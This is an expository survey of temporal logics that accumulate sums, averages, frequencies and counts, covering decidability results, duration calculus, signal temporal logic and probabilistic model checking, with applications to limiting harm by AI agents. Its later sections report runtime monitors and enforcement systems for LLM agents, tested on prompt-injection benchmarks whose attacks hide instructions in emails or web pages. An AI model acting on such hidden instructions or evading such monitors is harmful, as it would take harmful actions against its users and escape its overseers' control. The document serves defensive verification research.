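In general, the algorithm uses one variable per transition in the model to count how often a run takes that transition. Further conditions ensure that these counts belong to a connected path. For nested operators, the algorithm adds new variables and includes the earlier counts in the later sums. The result is a sentence of *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication of variables. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that this theory is decidable.

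Boker and colleagues give a triply exponential upper bound on the worst-case running time and show that no algorithm is likely to do much better. The bound grows steeply with the number of nested operators, but the deployment rule has only one.

LTL describes one run at a time, and Boker and colleagues show that it stays decidable with assertions about the long-run average of an entire run. A designer could require that someone cleans up after every fallen crate and that the long-run average damage is at most 0.01. The algorithm looks for a run that violates the specification:

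1. Because a long-run average is prefix independent, an assertion about it is either true at every step of a run or false at every step.
2. With n such assertions, the algorithm goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. In each case it replaces the assertions by their truth values, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula.
3. It then searches the model for a run that satisfies this formula and whose averages match the chosen truth values.

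The limit on average damage still accepts both bursts and the thinning run.

### The reduction from two-counter machines

Adding prefix assertions to a logic that has EG or E(φ U ψ) makes model checking undecidable. CTL, the standard branching-time logic, has both operators, and LTL can express the same conditions, so no general model-checking algorithm exists for either logic once it includes assertions about the sum or average so far. Model checking remains undecidable even if every assertion compares a sum with zero.

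Boker and colleagues prove it with a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer with a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether the counter is zero and continue at a different line depending on the answer. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. The following program adds x to y:

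1. If x = 0, go to line 5. Otherwise go to line 2.
2. Subtract 1 from x.
3. Add 1 to y.
4. Go to line 1.
5. Halt.

The proof turns any such program into a finite model with one state per line and two numeric quantities, u and v. A line that adds 1 to x becomes a state where u = 1, and a line that subtracts 1 from x becomes a state where u = −1, so Sum(u) always equals x. In the same way, Sum(v) always equals y.

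The model's transitions can't depend on these sums, so the model can't carry out the test in line 1. Instead, it can move from line 1 either to a state labeled "x is zero" and continue at line 5, or to a state labeled "x is positive" and continue at line 2. Both moves are possible whatever the true value of x, so the label can be wrong.

The formula then rules out wrong guesses. Let ψ be the condition that Sum(u) = 0 wherever the label is "x is zero" and Sum(u) ≠ 0 wherever it is "x is positive", and likewise for y and v. If x starts at 2, the correct guesses are "positive", "positive" and "zero". A run whose first guess is "zero" violates ψ because Sum(u) is still 2.

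Exactly one run of the model guesses correctly every time, and it follows the machine's actual computation. The formula

EG(ψ ∧ not halted)

is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check this formula on every model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

EF is too weak for this proof because it only tests the totals at the end of a run, and a run with wrong guesses can end with the same totals as a run with correct ones. EG and "until" can require every intermediate guess to be correct, so checking them depends on the order of the steps as well as how many times each transition is taken.

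The proof also works when the model contains no numbers. Two steps in which a fact is true can represent +1, two steps in which it is false can represent −1, and one of each can represent 0. The total is then zero exactly when the fact has been true in half of the steps so far. Boker and colleagues leave open whether model checking is also undecidable with a single numeric quantity.

The deployment rule remains decidable if a designer writes it in LTL, as G(deploy → Sum(risk) < 10), because every run satisfies this formula exactly when the model satisfies the AG version. The general algorithm doesn't cover the rule "after every deployment, the agent eventually brings its risk back to exactly zero", because "eventually, on every run" is the negation of an EG formula. A particular case of this rule may still be easy to prove.

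### Frequencies instead of sums

Even logics that only compare how often things happen can be undecidable. In 2012, Bollig, Decker and Leucker proposed *frequency LTL*, which relaxes "until". Their formula φ U^≥r ψ requires ψ to hold at some step and φ to hold in at least a share r of the steps before it. With r = ½, a designer could require the robot to be careful in at least half of the steps before some recharge, not necessarily the first. If the robot takes one careless step, recharges, takes two careful steps and recharges again, it satisfies the formula at the second recharge, because two of the four steps before that were careful.

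They claimed that satisfiability is undecidable for this logic. A formula is *satisfiable* if some run could satisfy it. A designer may want to check this because a specification that no run can satisfy contains a contradiction. The theorem was true, but Paul Gastin noticed a flaw in the proof. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2020) gave a corrected proof eight years later. The corrected proof again encodes a two-counter machine, and it tests whether two counts are equal by using "at least half" twice. If every step in a stretch is either an a or a b, and at least half are a's and at least half are b's, then there are equally many of both.

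Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, get the same result for a much simpler logic. It describes finite runs using only "eventually" and an operator for "in at least half of the steps so far", without "until" or "next". "Exactly half of the steps so far" can hold only after an even number of steps, so a formula can distinguish even steps from odd ones and recover part of what "next" can express. Satisfiability and model checking are both undecidable. Both become decidable, even with all the operators of LTL, under restrictions on where a formula may use percentages. Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, summarise these restrictions as a ban on nesting percentage operators or putting negation around them. They also report that frequency LTL has a similar decidable fragment.

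*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) gives each formula a value between 0 and 1, based on averages over the future of a run. A partly fulfilled requirement gets an intermediate value instead of counting as a failure. According to Antonelli and colleagues, no algorithm can compute these values in general, or even approximate them, although algorithms can approximate discounted sums.

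### Frequencies over an entire run

*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) adds one operator to LTL, Gᵖ φ, and avoids the frequency version of "until". Gᵖ φ requires φ to hold from at least a share p of the steps in an infinite run, measured by the lower limit. Unlike the averages of Boker and colleagues, this operator can apply to a complex formula, such as "if a crate falls, someone eventually cleans up".

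For a Markov chain, computing the probability that a run satisfies such a specification is no harder than for ordinary LTL. In a finite chain, every run eventually enters, with probability 1, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps visiting. For each group, the algorithm computes how often the run visits each state and how likely φ is to hold from there. Suppose the robot ends up in a group of three states, which it visits 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and φ holds from them with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The long-run share is then

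0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.93.

Almost every run that enters this group satisfies G^0.9 φ, and almost none satisfies G^0.95 φ. The algorithm can therefore replace each frequency requirement with a label on the states and check the rest with an ordinary LTL checker.

Choosing a policy in a Markov decision process is harder. Forejt and Krčál give an algorithm for formulas in which every required frequency is 1 and negation applies only to basic facts. Even then, the best policy may need infinite memory. In their example, a service must go down for maintenance infinitely often but must also answer queries with frequency 1. It can meet both requirements only by doing maintenance less and less often. If the maintenance were harmful, a planner that optimises for a frequency of 1 could therefore choose a policy under which harm becomes ever rarer but never stops.

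### Counting steps

Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2012), in *Counting CTL*, attach limits on numbers of steps to the operators of CTL. One of their examples is a cash machine that must not pay out after three errors in the same session:

AG ¬E(¬reset U_[#error ≥ 3] money).

The count restarts wherever the inner operator applies, and the condition "no reset" keeps it within one session. A similar formula could forbid an agent from deploying after three failed tests without a review in between. Ordinary CTL can often express such rules, but the formulas may be exponentially longer.

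Whether model checking is decidable depends on how formulas use subtraction. Model checking takes polynomial time when formulas limit a sum of counts, such as "at most 10 errors and warnings together", or a single difference, such as "no more messages received than sent". If formulas can join several differences with "and" or "or", they can encode two counters, which makes model checking undecidable. Satisfiability is undecidable if formulas can use subtraction at all.

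A designer can also restrict the model instead of the formula. *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (2017) studies counting logics on models in which no state lies on more than one simple loop.

### Frequencies in a series of known length

The logic of Antonelli and colleagues applies to finite series whose length is known in advance. Its formulas can state how often an outcome has occurred so far and whether the series can still reach a target frequency. In their example, an image generator should produce three male and three female engineers in six pictures. If the first three are male, the target can still be reached, but only if the last three are female. If the first four are male, the target is out of reach, and a monitor can report the failure two pictures before the end.

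The logic also covers the probability of reaching the target. If each picture shows a man with probability 0.75, independently of the others, a series that starts with three men has a 1 in 64 chance of ending in balance, while one that starts with two men and two women has a 37.5 percent chance. A target can therefore be possible but unlikely, and a monitor can use both the possibility and the probability to decide when to intervene. A series of known length with a finite set of possible outcomes has finitely many completions, so an algorithm can in principle try them all.

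The table compares the logics. A dash means that the works discussed here do not settle the question.

| Logic | What it accumulates | Satisfiability | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL and CTL | nothing | decidable | decidable |
| EX, EF, AX and AG with prefix assertions | sum or average so far | – | decidable |
| CTL or LTL with prefix assertions | sum or average so far | – | undecidable |
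| LTL with entire-run averages | long-run average | – | decidable |
| Averaging in LTL | average over later steps | – | undecidable, even approximately |
| Frequency LTL with "until" | share of steps before an event | undecidable | undecidable |
| "Eventually" with past majority | share of steps so far | undecidable | undecidable |
| LTL with Gᵖ | share of steps in an infinite run | – | decidable for Markov chains, and for some formulas on Markov decision processes |
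| Counting CTL without subtraction | number of steps before an event | decidable | decidable |
| Counting CTL with single differences | difference between counts | undecidable | decidable |
| Counting CTL with combined differences | several differences | undecidable | undecidable |
| Frequencies on finite series | share so far, in a series of known length | decidable | decidable |

For frequency LTL, the model-checking entry follows from the satisfiability entry, because a model that allows every possible run has a run satisfying a formula exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

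### What undecidability leaves possible

An undecidability result means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and every formula in a logic. A particular specification may still be possible to check. Many AI agents pose a problem even when the specification contains no sums, because model checking is undecidable even for very simple logics if the model is as expressive as a general computer program (*Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures*). A designer therefore has to work with a simplified, usually finite model in any case.

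Comparing gross harm with a fixed limit doesn't make verification undecidable in such a model, because the costs are never negative and the checker can stop counting at the limit. If reviews didn't lower the risk score, for example, the deployment rule would need only the values 0 to 9 and "10 or more", assuming whole-number costs. State augmentation adds these 11 values to the model, and an ordinary model checker can then verify any CTL or LTL formula that uses them. Simulating a two-counter machine requires totals that rise and fall without bound, and therefore net accounting, averages or comparisons between two totals. This is a further reason to limit gross harm rather than net harm.

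Bounds also help when a total can fall. Suppose reviews can't take the risk score below 0, and the agent must not make an edit that would take it above 30. The score then has only 31 possible values, and the agent can no longer save up reviews for later. The agent's software has to enforce both bounds, because if they exist only in the model, the proof doesn't apply to the real agent.

A bounded horizon also makes every sum finite. Over 10,000 steps, edits and reviews can only produce scores between −20,000 and 30,000. A checker that stores both the step and the score has to consider up to about 500 million combinations for each state of the original model. That may be feasible for one sum but hardly for two, and the result doesn't cover anything after the last step.

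A *sound but incomplete* method reports that a rule holds only when it has found a proof, and otherwise gives no verdict. It might look for a simple bound that every transition preserves. If two reviews must follow each edit, every cycle changes the score by 3 − 4 = −1, so an agent that starts at 0 never has a score above 3. This bound is valid in every CTL or LTL formula that mentions the score. The method would find no proof for some safe workflows, and the owner would then have to simplify the workflow or look for a proof by hand.

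Monitoring also remains possible. To check the deployment rule, a monitor adds each step's change to the score and raises an alarm if the agent deploys when the score is 10 or more. It can evaluate Sum(v) and Avg(v) at every step, even when they appear in a formula from an undecidable logic.

Undecidability limits how early a monitor can reach a verdict. As *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams* (2020) explains, the verdict depends on whether all, some or none of the possible continuations satisfy the formula. To give the right verdict at every step, a monitor would have to decide whether a satisfying or violating continuation exists, and no algorithm can always do that for a logic with undecidable satisfiability. A practical monitor may therefore keep returning "?" (inconclusive) for some time after a violation has become unavoidable.

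## Limits on duration, count and sum within time windows

The sums in the previous section start at the beginning of a run. Many practical limits instead cover a time window of fixed length, such as "the warehouse robot may block a fire exit for at most one minute in any hour". These limits suit harm that wears off. Smoke disperses and an overheated cable cools, so the danger depends on how much builds up within a certain time. Engineers have written such limits for burners, power grids and insulin pumps, and similar specification languages can describe the logs of AI agents.

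### Duration calculus and the gas burner

Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and A. P. Ravn introduced duration calculus in 1991, after a case study of a gas burner revealed requirements that the formal languages of the time couldn't express. A burner leaks whenever gas flows without a flame. Some leaking is unavoidable, because gas must flow briefly before it ignites and the controller needs time to detect that a flame has gone out. In *Duration Calculus*, Hansen and Zhou assume that normal ventilation prevents a dangerous build-up as long as leaks take up at most one twentieth of any interval of a minute or more. Without the minimum length, every leak would violate the requirement as soon as it started.

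Let Leak(t) be 1 while the burner leaks and 0 otherwise. The *duration* of the leak in an interval from b to e is the integral of Leak over that interval, which is the total time spent leaking. The requirement is

20 ∫ Leak(t) dt ≤ e − b, for every interval [b, e] with e − b ≥ 60 seconds.

Duration calculus leaves the endpoints implicit and writes ℓ for the interval's length, so lecture slides from the University of Freiburg (2014) shorten this to ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ ∫L ≤ ℓ/20. A monitor needs to store only the last two minutes, because any longer interval can be split into pieces of one to two minutes, and if every piece meets the limit, so does the whole interval.

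Hansen and Zhou's design for the burner uses two simpler rules:

- Each leak lasts at most one second.
- At least 30 seconds pass between one leak and the next.

A controller can follow these rules with two timers, without adding up leak times. The rules also imply the requirement. If an interval of length ℓ contains n leaks, the n − 1 gaps between them lie inside the interval and last at least 30 seconds each, so 30(n − 1) ≤ ℓ and therefore n ≤ ℓ/30 + 1. Each leak lasts at most one second, so the total leak time is also at most ℓ/30 + 1. This bound is no more than ℓ/20 exactly when ℓ ≥ 60, the minimum length in the requirement.

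A burner that leaks for one second, waits 30 seconds and repeats this forever obeys both rules. It leaks for about 46 minutes a day, while the requirement would allow 72. Neither amount is dangerous if the assumption about ventilation is correct. In a sealed room the gas would accumulate, but the proof would still be valid because it only concerns leak times.

*Hybrid Systems in TLA* specifies the same burner in another formal language, at three levels of detail, and sketches proofs that each lower level implements the one above. This approach replaces a cumulative requirement with rules that a controller can follow step by step, but someone has to find suitable rules and a proof. No algorithm can do this in every case, because duration calculus is undecidable even in its propositional form. Chetcuti Sperandio gives a decision method for a restricted part of the calculus.

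### Measuring how long a condition holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that change over time, such as a speed or a voltage. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its temporal operators specify the time intervals over which statements are evaluated. For example, G_[0,60](speed ≤ 30) means that the speed stays at or below 30 for the next 60 seconds.

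An STL formula also has a *robustness* value, the margin by which it holds or fails. For a basic statement, this is the distance from the threshold. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. If the robot's speed limit is 30 for the next minute, the formula's robustness is 4 when its highest speed is 26 and −3 when its highest speed is 33. Because "always" depends only on the worst moment, the value is −3 whether the robot reaches 33 once or drives at 33 for the whole minute.

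Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator that measures total time. The formula C_I^τ φ is true at time t if

the number of time steps in the interval t + I at which φ holds is at least τ.

This is a lower bound. A designer can limit φ to at most τ′ of the |I| steps in an interval by requiring that "not φ" holds for at least |I| − τ′ of them.

The robustness of the new operator is the τ-th largest margin in the interval. Suppose the robot has to stay below 80 decibels in at least four of six minutes, and the readings are 71, 74, 76, 77, 81 and 82. The margins below 80 are 9, 6, 4, 3, −1 and −2. The fourth largest is 3, so the verdict stays the same even if every reading is off by less than 3 decibels. The value would still be 3 if the loudest reading were 120 instead of 82, because the operator counts the minutes over the limit without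 measuring how far over they are.

Duration calculus was designed to express such totals. Discrete-time STL can also express them if it allows single-step intervals, because a designer can list every combination of steps that meets the requirement. For "at least 10 of 20 steps", that would take 184,756 combinations. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that STL can't express such totals and that they know of no other temporal logic that can. The advantage of their new operator is that it allows a short formula and an efficient monitor.

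### Power grids and insulin pumps

Chen and colleagues apply the operator to an engineering standard for solar panels, batteries and other small generators that feed a power grid. The standard limits how long these generators may push the voltage above each of several levels, given as multiples of the normal peak.

| Voltage level | Total time above it in any one-minute window |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | at most 16 milliseconds |
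| 1.4 | at most 3 milliseconds |
| 1.7 | at most 1.6 milliseconds |
| 2.0 | never |

With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, so the third row of the table requires the voltage to stay below 1.7 for at least 599,984 of them. The operator doesn't measure how far the voltage exceeds a threshold, but setting several thresholds, with less time allowed above the higher ones, partly makes up for this.

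The monitor keeps the margins from the current window in two sorted structures, one for the τ largest and one for the rest. Processing each new reading takes time proportional to log τ + log(w − τ), where w is the number of steps in the window. If the designer needs only a verdict, not a robustness value, the monitor can keep a running count instead, adding 1 when a step violates the condition and subtracting 1 when that step leaves the window.

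In a simulated grid with two short circuits, the monitor detected a violation after 0.072 seconds. In a run without short circuits, it could confirm compliance only near the end of the minute, because a few milliseconds of high voltage in the remaining time could still have broken the limit. Over 100 simulated minutes, stopping each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain cut the total simulation time from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds. Monitoring took about 200 seconds, compared with more than 16 hours for a simpler version of the monitor.

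The second application is an artificial pancreas, an insulin pump controlled by a glucose sensor. In any 24 hours, the patient's blood glucose should be below 70 mg/dL less than 4 percent of the time, above 180 less than 25 percent of the time, and between the two at least 70 percent of the time. In one simulated day, the patient had three periods of high glucose, lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. None came near the 360-minute limit alone, but together they lasted 380 minutes. The monitor reported the violation at about 20:55.

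For the three limits together, early stopping cut the simulation time for 100 days from 11.6 to 10.1 seconds, but the monitor took 92 seconds. The monitor therefore added far more time than it saved in the simulation, though less than one second of computing per day would be no obstacle in a real pump. The specification is more of a concern because, with a reading every five minutes, it allows 55 minutes of low glucose a day, even in one stretch, and treats a mild low the same as a life-threatening one. A designer would have to add a limit on the length of each episode and a lower threshold that the patient's glucose must never fall below.

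### Averages, weights and counts

Other extensions of temporal logic accumulate different quantities. Chen and colleagues describe averaged STL as having operators that average over an interval instead of comparing a total time with a limit. Signal convolution logic weights each moment in the window using a function called a kernel, which the designer chooses. A flat kernel gives the share of time for which a condition holds. A kernel that gives older moments less weight could describe harm that wears off gradually, whereas a plain window counts a harmful step in full until it leaves the window and then ignores it. However, signal convolution logic has no "until" operator, and Chen and colleagues object that users have to understand kernels to write a specification.

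*Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (Madnani, Krishna and Pandya, 2015) defines operators that count events instead of measuring time. The operator C_I^{≥n} φ requires φ to hold at least n times within the interval I. In the paper's example, an exercise bicycle checks that the rider's heart beats at least 90 and fewer than 120 times between the second and third minute after the start. Another operator combines "until" with a count and a deadline, as in "pedal slowly until the odometer has given 1,000 pulses, which must take between one and two minutes".

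Madnani and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula in their logic is satisfiable, as long as runs are finite and consist of separate, time-stamped events. The unrestricted sums in the previous section made this kind of question undecidable, but here every formula compares a count with a fixed number. The algorithm may still be impractical, because its running time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The running time is more manageable if no formula requires an event at an exact moment.

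### Sums in event records

A bank's rule might be that no customer withdraws more than 10,000 euros within 30 days. The logics above would need a separate formula for each customer. *Metric first-order temporal logic* has variables for data such as names and amounts, so one formula covers all customers, including those who open an account later. With aggregation operators, which compute counts and sums over the matching events, the rule is

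for every customer u: SUM of a over ONCE_[0,30] withdraw(u, n, a) ≤ 10,000.

Here withdraw(u, n, a) records that customer u withdrew amount a in transaction n, and ONCE_[0,30] selects the events of the last 30 days. The transaction number ensures that two withdrawals of the same amount both count.

MonPoly, a monitor that David Basin and colleagues presented in 2011, checks event logs against formulas in this logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check a rule that an agent may operate a device at most twice within six hours. In the paper's test log, the agent operates a device at hours 0, 2 and 5, and MonPoly reports a violation at hour 5. Actions at hours 30, 33 and 40 cause no alarm because no six-hour window contains more than two of them.

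### Replaying recorded runs of AI agents

Kekatos and colleagues wrote that log themselves. For their main study, they used runs that other researchers had already recorded, taken from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo is a collection of tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of actions that each look harmless until the last one does the damage. They checked these records against five general rules. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data to others, or operating or reconfiguring a device.

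| Recorded runs | Number flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across the 22 models in the collection, the rules flagged 48 to 92 percent of the successful attacks and 17 to 35 percent of the harmless runs. With GPT-4o, the alarm came before the final harmful action in 52 percent of the successful attacks, early enough for a live monitor to intervene. On STAC, two independently built or formally verified monitors flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly, but it does not show that the rules are good.

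These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the records lack most of what the rules refer to. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval event, and only six of the STAC chains do. Without approvals, the rules flag every action of a risky kind, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have done the same. The effect is clearest in banking, where the rules flagged 97 percent of the successful attacks but also 79 percent of the harmless runs, since customers ask a banking agent to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions automatically.

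A rule that uses more of the history did better than flagging every payment. It flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear in the customer's earlier account data. On the banking runs, this cut the share of harmless runs with a payment alarm from 44 to 24 percent, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79 to 70 percent. The harmless sample had only 25 runs, but in a pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms.

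None of the attack collections records the time of each action, so Kekatos and colleagues could test limits over hours or days only on logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that MonPoly can evaluate such limits, but not how well the limits separate harmful from harmless behavior. The collections do record the order of actions, which is enough to test a limit on the number of payments per run, but none of the five rules was of this kind.

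Kekatos and colleagues propose that future records contain twelve items for each action, including the time, the recipient, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. These extra items would not be enough to check approvals in AgentDojo, where the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent has to ask before it changes anything. The user clearly gives permission before the change in 52.5 percent of τ-bench's recorded runs, compared with 0.6 percent in STAC.

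### Enforcing rules while an agent runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, go further and block forbidden actions before they happen. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the customer who owns it". It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes an action, such as looking up an order.
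2. Agent-C adds the action to the record of the session and looks up any database values that the rules mention.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether the extended record still has some continuation that satisfies all the rules.
4. If it has one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the action and makes the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it records an error message instead.

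Kamath and colleagues prove that a record that satisfies the rules still satisfies them after any action Agent-C allows. But no finite record can show that a rule about the future, such as "the agent closes every file it opens", has been broken. Agent-C checks these rules when the model tries to finish, and ends the session with an error if a required action is missing, so the guarantee for whole sessions covers only those that end normally.

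In tests on τ-bench, the share of behavior that conformed to the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues report no harm in 34 additional tasks in which simulated users tried to make the agent break the rules.

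If the proof is right and the software follows it, 100 percent conformance is the only possible result, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works. They can't show that the rules cover everything harmful, and the zero-harm figure covers only the malicious actions that the researchers listed for each task. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because the proof doesn't imply it. Agent-C also had an advantage that the replay study lacked, because Kamath and colleagues added an action called "action_confirmed" to τ-bench, which gives the rules an explicit event to refer to.

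Agent-C's temporal rules concern the order of actions. They have no clock times, counts or sums, so they can't directly express a limit such as "at most 1,000 euros in refunds per customer in 30 days". But the rules can refer to database values, so a developer could have the database compute the total. Agent-C would then reject any refund that would take the total over the limit. This is state augmentation with the running total in the database, and the guarantee would depend on the database computing that total correctly.

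### Calendar windows and sliding windows

A limit per window must also specify where each window begins. A *calendar window* starts at fixed times, such as the first day of each month. A *sliding window* always covers the most recent period, such as the last 30 days.

With a limit of L per calendar window, a system can do L units of harm at the end of one window and another L at the start of the next. For example, if a bank limits withdrawals to 10,000 euros per calendar month, a customer can withdraw 10,000 euros just before midnight on 31 January and another 10,000 just after. The most harm possible in a period as long as one window is 2L, because such a period can overlap at most two windows. A sliding 30-day window prevents the customer from making the second withdrawal until the first is more than 30 days old.

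Calendar windows are easier to monitor because they need only one running total, which the monitor resets at each boundary. A sliding window requires a record of every amount still inside it. For a 30-day window, a bank with many transactions can save memory by storing one subtotal per day and adding today's subtotal to those of the previous 30 days. This sum covers slightly more than 30 days, so the monitor may raise an alarm too early but never too late.

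Over longer periods the two kinds of window hardly differ. Both allow L in every window indefinitely, so the customer could withdraw about 1.2 million euros in ten years under either. The following table applies two sliding limits to the test runs, one on the number of harmful steps, as in a limit on duration, and one on the sum of the harm.

| Test run | At most 100 harmful steps in any 10,000 | At most 100 units of harm in any 10,000 steps |
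|---|---|---|
| Steady | fails at step 100 | passes |
| Early burst | fails at step 100 | fails at step 100 |
| Late burst | fails at step 10,100 | fails at step 10,100 |
| Thinning | passes | passes |
| Rare harm | passes in any run of realistic length | fails with probability 1 |

A limit on the count treats 0.01 units of harm the same as 100, so it rejects steady harm almost at once and accepts rare harm, although both do the same expected harm. A limit on the sum is therefore better when damage varies in size. Here it accepts and rejects the same cases as the direct window condition on averages.

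Calendar windows of 10,000 steps, starting at step 0, would give the same results as sliding windows for all five runs. The results differ for a burst of 200 harmful steps, from step 9,900 to step 10,099, in which each step adds one unit of harm. The calendar limit accepts this burst because 100 units fall on each side of the boundary, while the sliding limit rejects it at step 10,000.

Both limits catch the late burst whenever it happens. The limit on the sum still allows the steady run to do 10,000 units of harm in every million steps, but a designer can lower this rate by adding a limit over a longer window, such as at most 1,000 units in any million steps. The window's length should depend on how long the harm lasts, which regulators also have to consider when they set averaging periods for pollution. Gas from a leaking burner disperses within minutes, so a window of a minute or two is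 enough. An injury may never heal, so a limit on injuries should be a budget that covers the whole run.

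## Expected cost in probabilistic model checking

The limits in the previous section apply to one run at a time. When outcomes depend on chance, the owner of the warehouse robot may also want to know before deployment how much harm to expect and how likely a run is to exceed a given amount. Probabilistic model checkers compute these numbers from a Markov decision process or from a Markov chain, which models chance without choices. PRISM and Storm are two widely used checkers. Storm's latest release, 1.13.0, dates from May 2026.

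Both tools accept formulas of *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which replaces CTL's "on some run" and "on every run" with probabilities. For example, P<0.01 [ F "error" ] is true in a state if a system starting there has a probability below 0.01 of ever reaching an error. If P<0.01 is replaced with P=?, the tools return the probability itself.

In a Markov decision process, the probability also depends on the policy. According to Storm's *Properties*, the tool checks an upper limit against the policy that gives the highest probability, and a lower limit against the one that gives the lowest. A true formula therefore holds for every policy the model allows. A query for the probability itself has to specify Pmin or Pmax.

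### The reward operators

Specifications use the R operator for expected costs in the same way they use P for probabilities. Both tools call the costs "rewards", even when they measure harm. Suppose a robot's task costs 1 per step and ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The model has two states, "working" with cost 1 and "done" with cost 0.

| Expected cost | PRISM | Storm | Value in the example |
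|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 30 steps | R=? [ C<=30 ] | R=? [ C<=30 ] | 9.58 |
| Until the task is done | R=? [ F "done" ] | R=? [ F "done" ] | 10 |
| At step 30 exactly | R=? [ I=30 ] | R=? [ I=30 ] | 0.042 |
| Per step in the long run | R=? [ S ] | R=? [ LRA ] | 0 |

Let c(s) be the cost of state s and P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′. The tools compute the four values as follows:

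- For the first t steps, start with x₀(s) = 0 and apply xₖ₊₁(s) = c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) xₖ(s′) t times.
- Until a target, solve x(s) = c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) x(s′), with x = 0 in the target. In the example this is x = 1 + 0.9x, so x = 10.
- At step t, start with y₀(s) = c(s) and apply yₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) yₖ(s′) t times.
- In the long run, multiply each state's cost by the share of time the system spends there, and add up the results.

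If the system has choices, the first three equations take the highest or lowest value over the available actions at each step. Long-run averages need an extra stage, which finds the groups of states where a policy can stay forever and estimates the best average in each. According to *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), a tool can save work by ignoring groups that contribute little to the result. For example, a group that is reached with probability 0.001 and has an average between 0 and 20 contributes at most 0.02. PRISM supports long-run averages only for models without choices, whereas Storm also supports them for Markov decision processes.

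The *Reward-based properties* page of PRISM's manual also describes an operator, C, for the total cost over the whole run, and an optional discount factor. Every operator except the one for a single instant requires nonnegative costs, so benefits can't offset harm.

### When the target may never be reached

Suppose the robot also breaks down permanently with probability 0.001 at each step, and a broken robot causes no further cost. It then completes its task with probability 0.1/0.101, or about 99 percent, and its expected total cost is 1/0.101, or about 9.9. But PRISM returns infinity for the expected cost until the task is done, as it does whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. PRISM's developers chose this rule because a system that never reaches its goal usually keeps accumulating cost, for example when the cost is time.

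In a Markov decision process, the highest expected cost is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the lowest is finite only if at least one policy does. A planner therefore can't lower its cost by never finishing. Other tools define expected cost differently. PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a simulator that counts the cost up to the last state when a simulated run misses the target. For a limit on harm, assigning infinite cost to a missed target is safer because infinite cost exceeds every limit. A designer who wants a finite number can use "done or broken down" as the target.

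Counting also stops when the target is reached. If the target is "parcel delivered", crates that the robot breaks on its way back are not counted. The test runs have no target, so the next table applies the other operators to them.

| Test run | First 10,000 steps | Whole run | At step 10,500 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early burst | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
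| Late burst | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Thinning | 100 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Rare harm | 100 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Steady and rare harm have the same values in every column because their expected costs are equal at every step. A limit on the probability that total harm exceeds 100 units in the first 10,000 steps can distinguish them, since only rare harm can exceed that amount.

### An average of 10 and a limit for 99 percent of runs

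The robot with the one-state task has an expected cost of exactly 10, so it satisfies R<=10 [ F "done" ]. Yet 4.2 percent of its runs (0.9³⁰) cost more than 30. An owner who plans for single runs may prefer the requirement "with probability at least 0.99, finish within cost B". The robot finishes within cost B with probability 1 − 0.9^B. Since 0.9⁴³ ≈ 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, the smallest B that meets this requirement, called a *quantile*, is 44.

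Quantiles can be very sensitive to small risks. With a breakdown probability of 0.001 per step, the smallest sufficient budget rises from 44 to 87. With 0.0011, no budget is enough, because the robot completes only 98.9 percent of its tasks however long it works.

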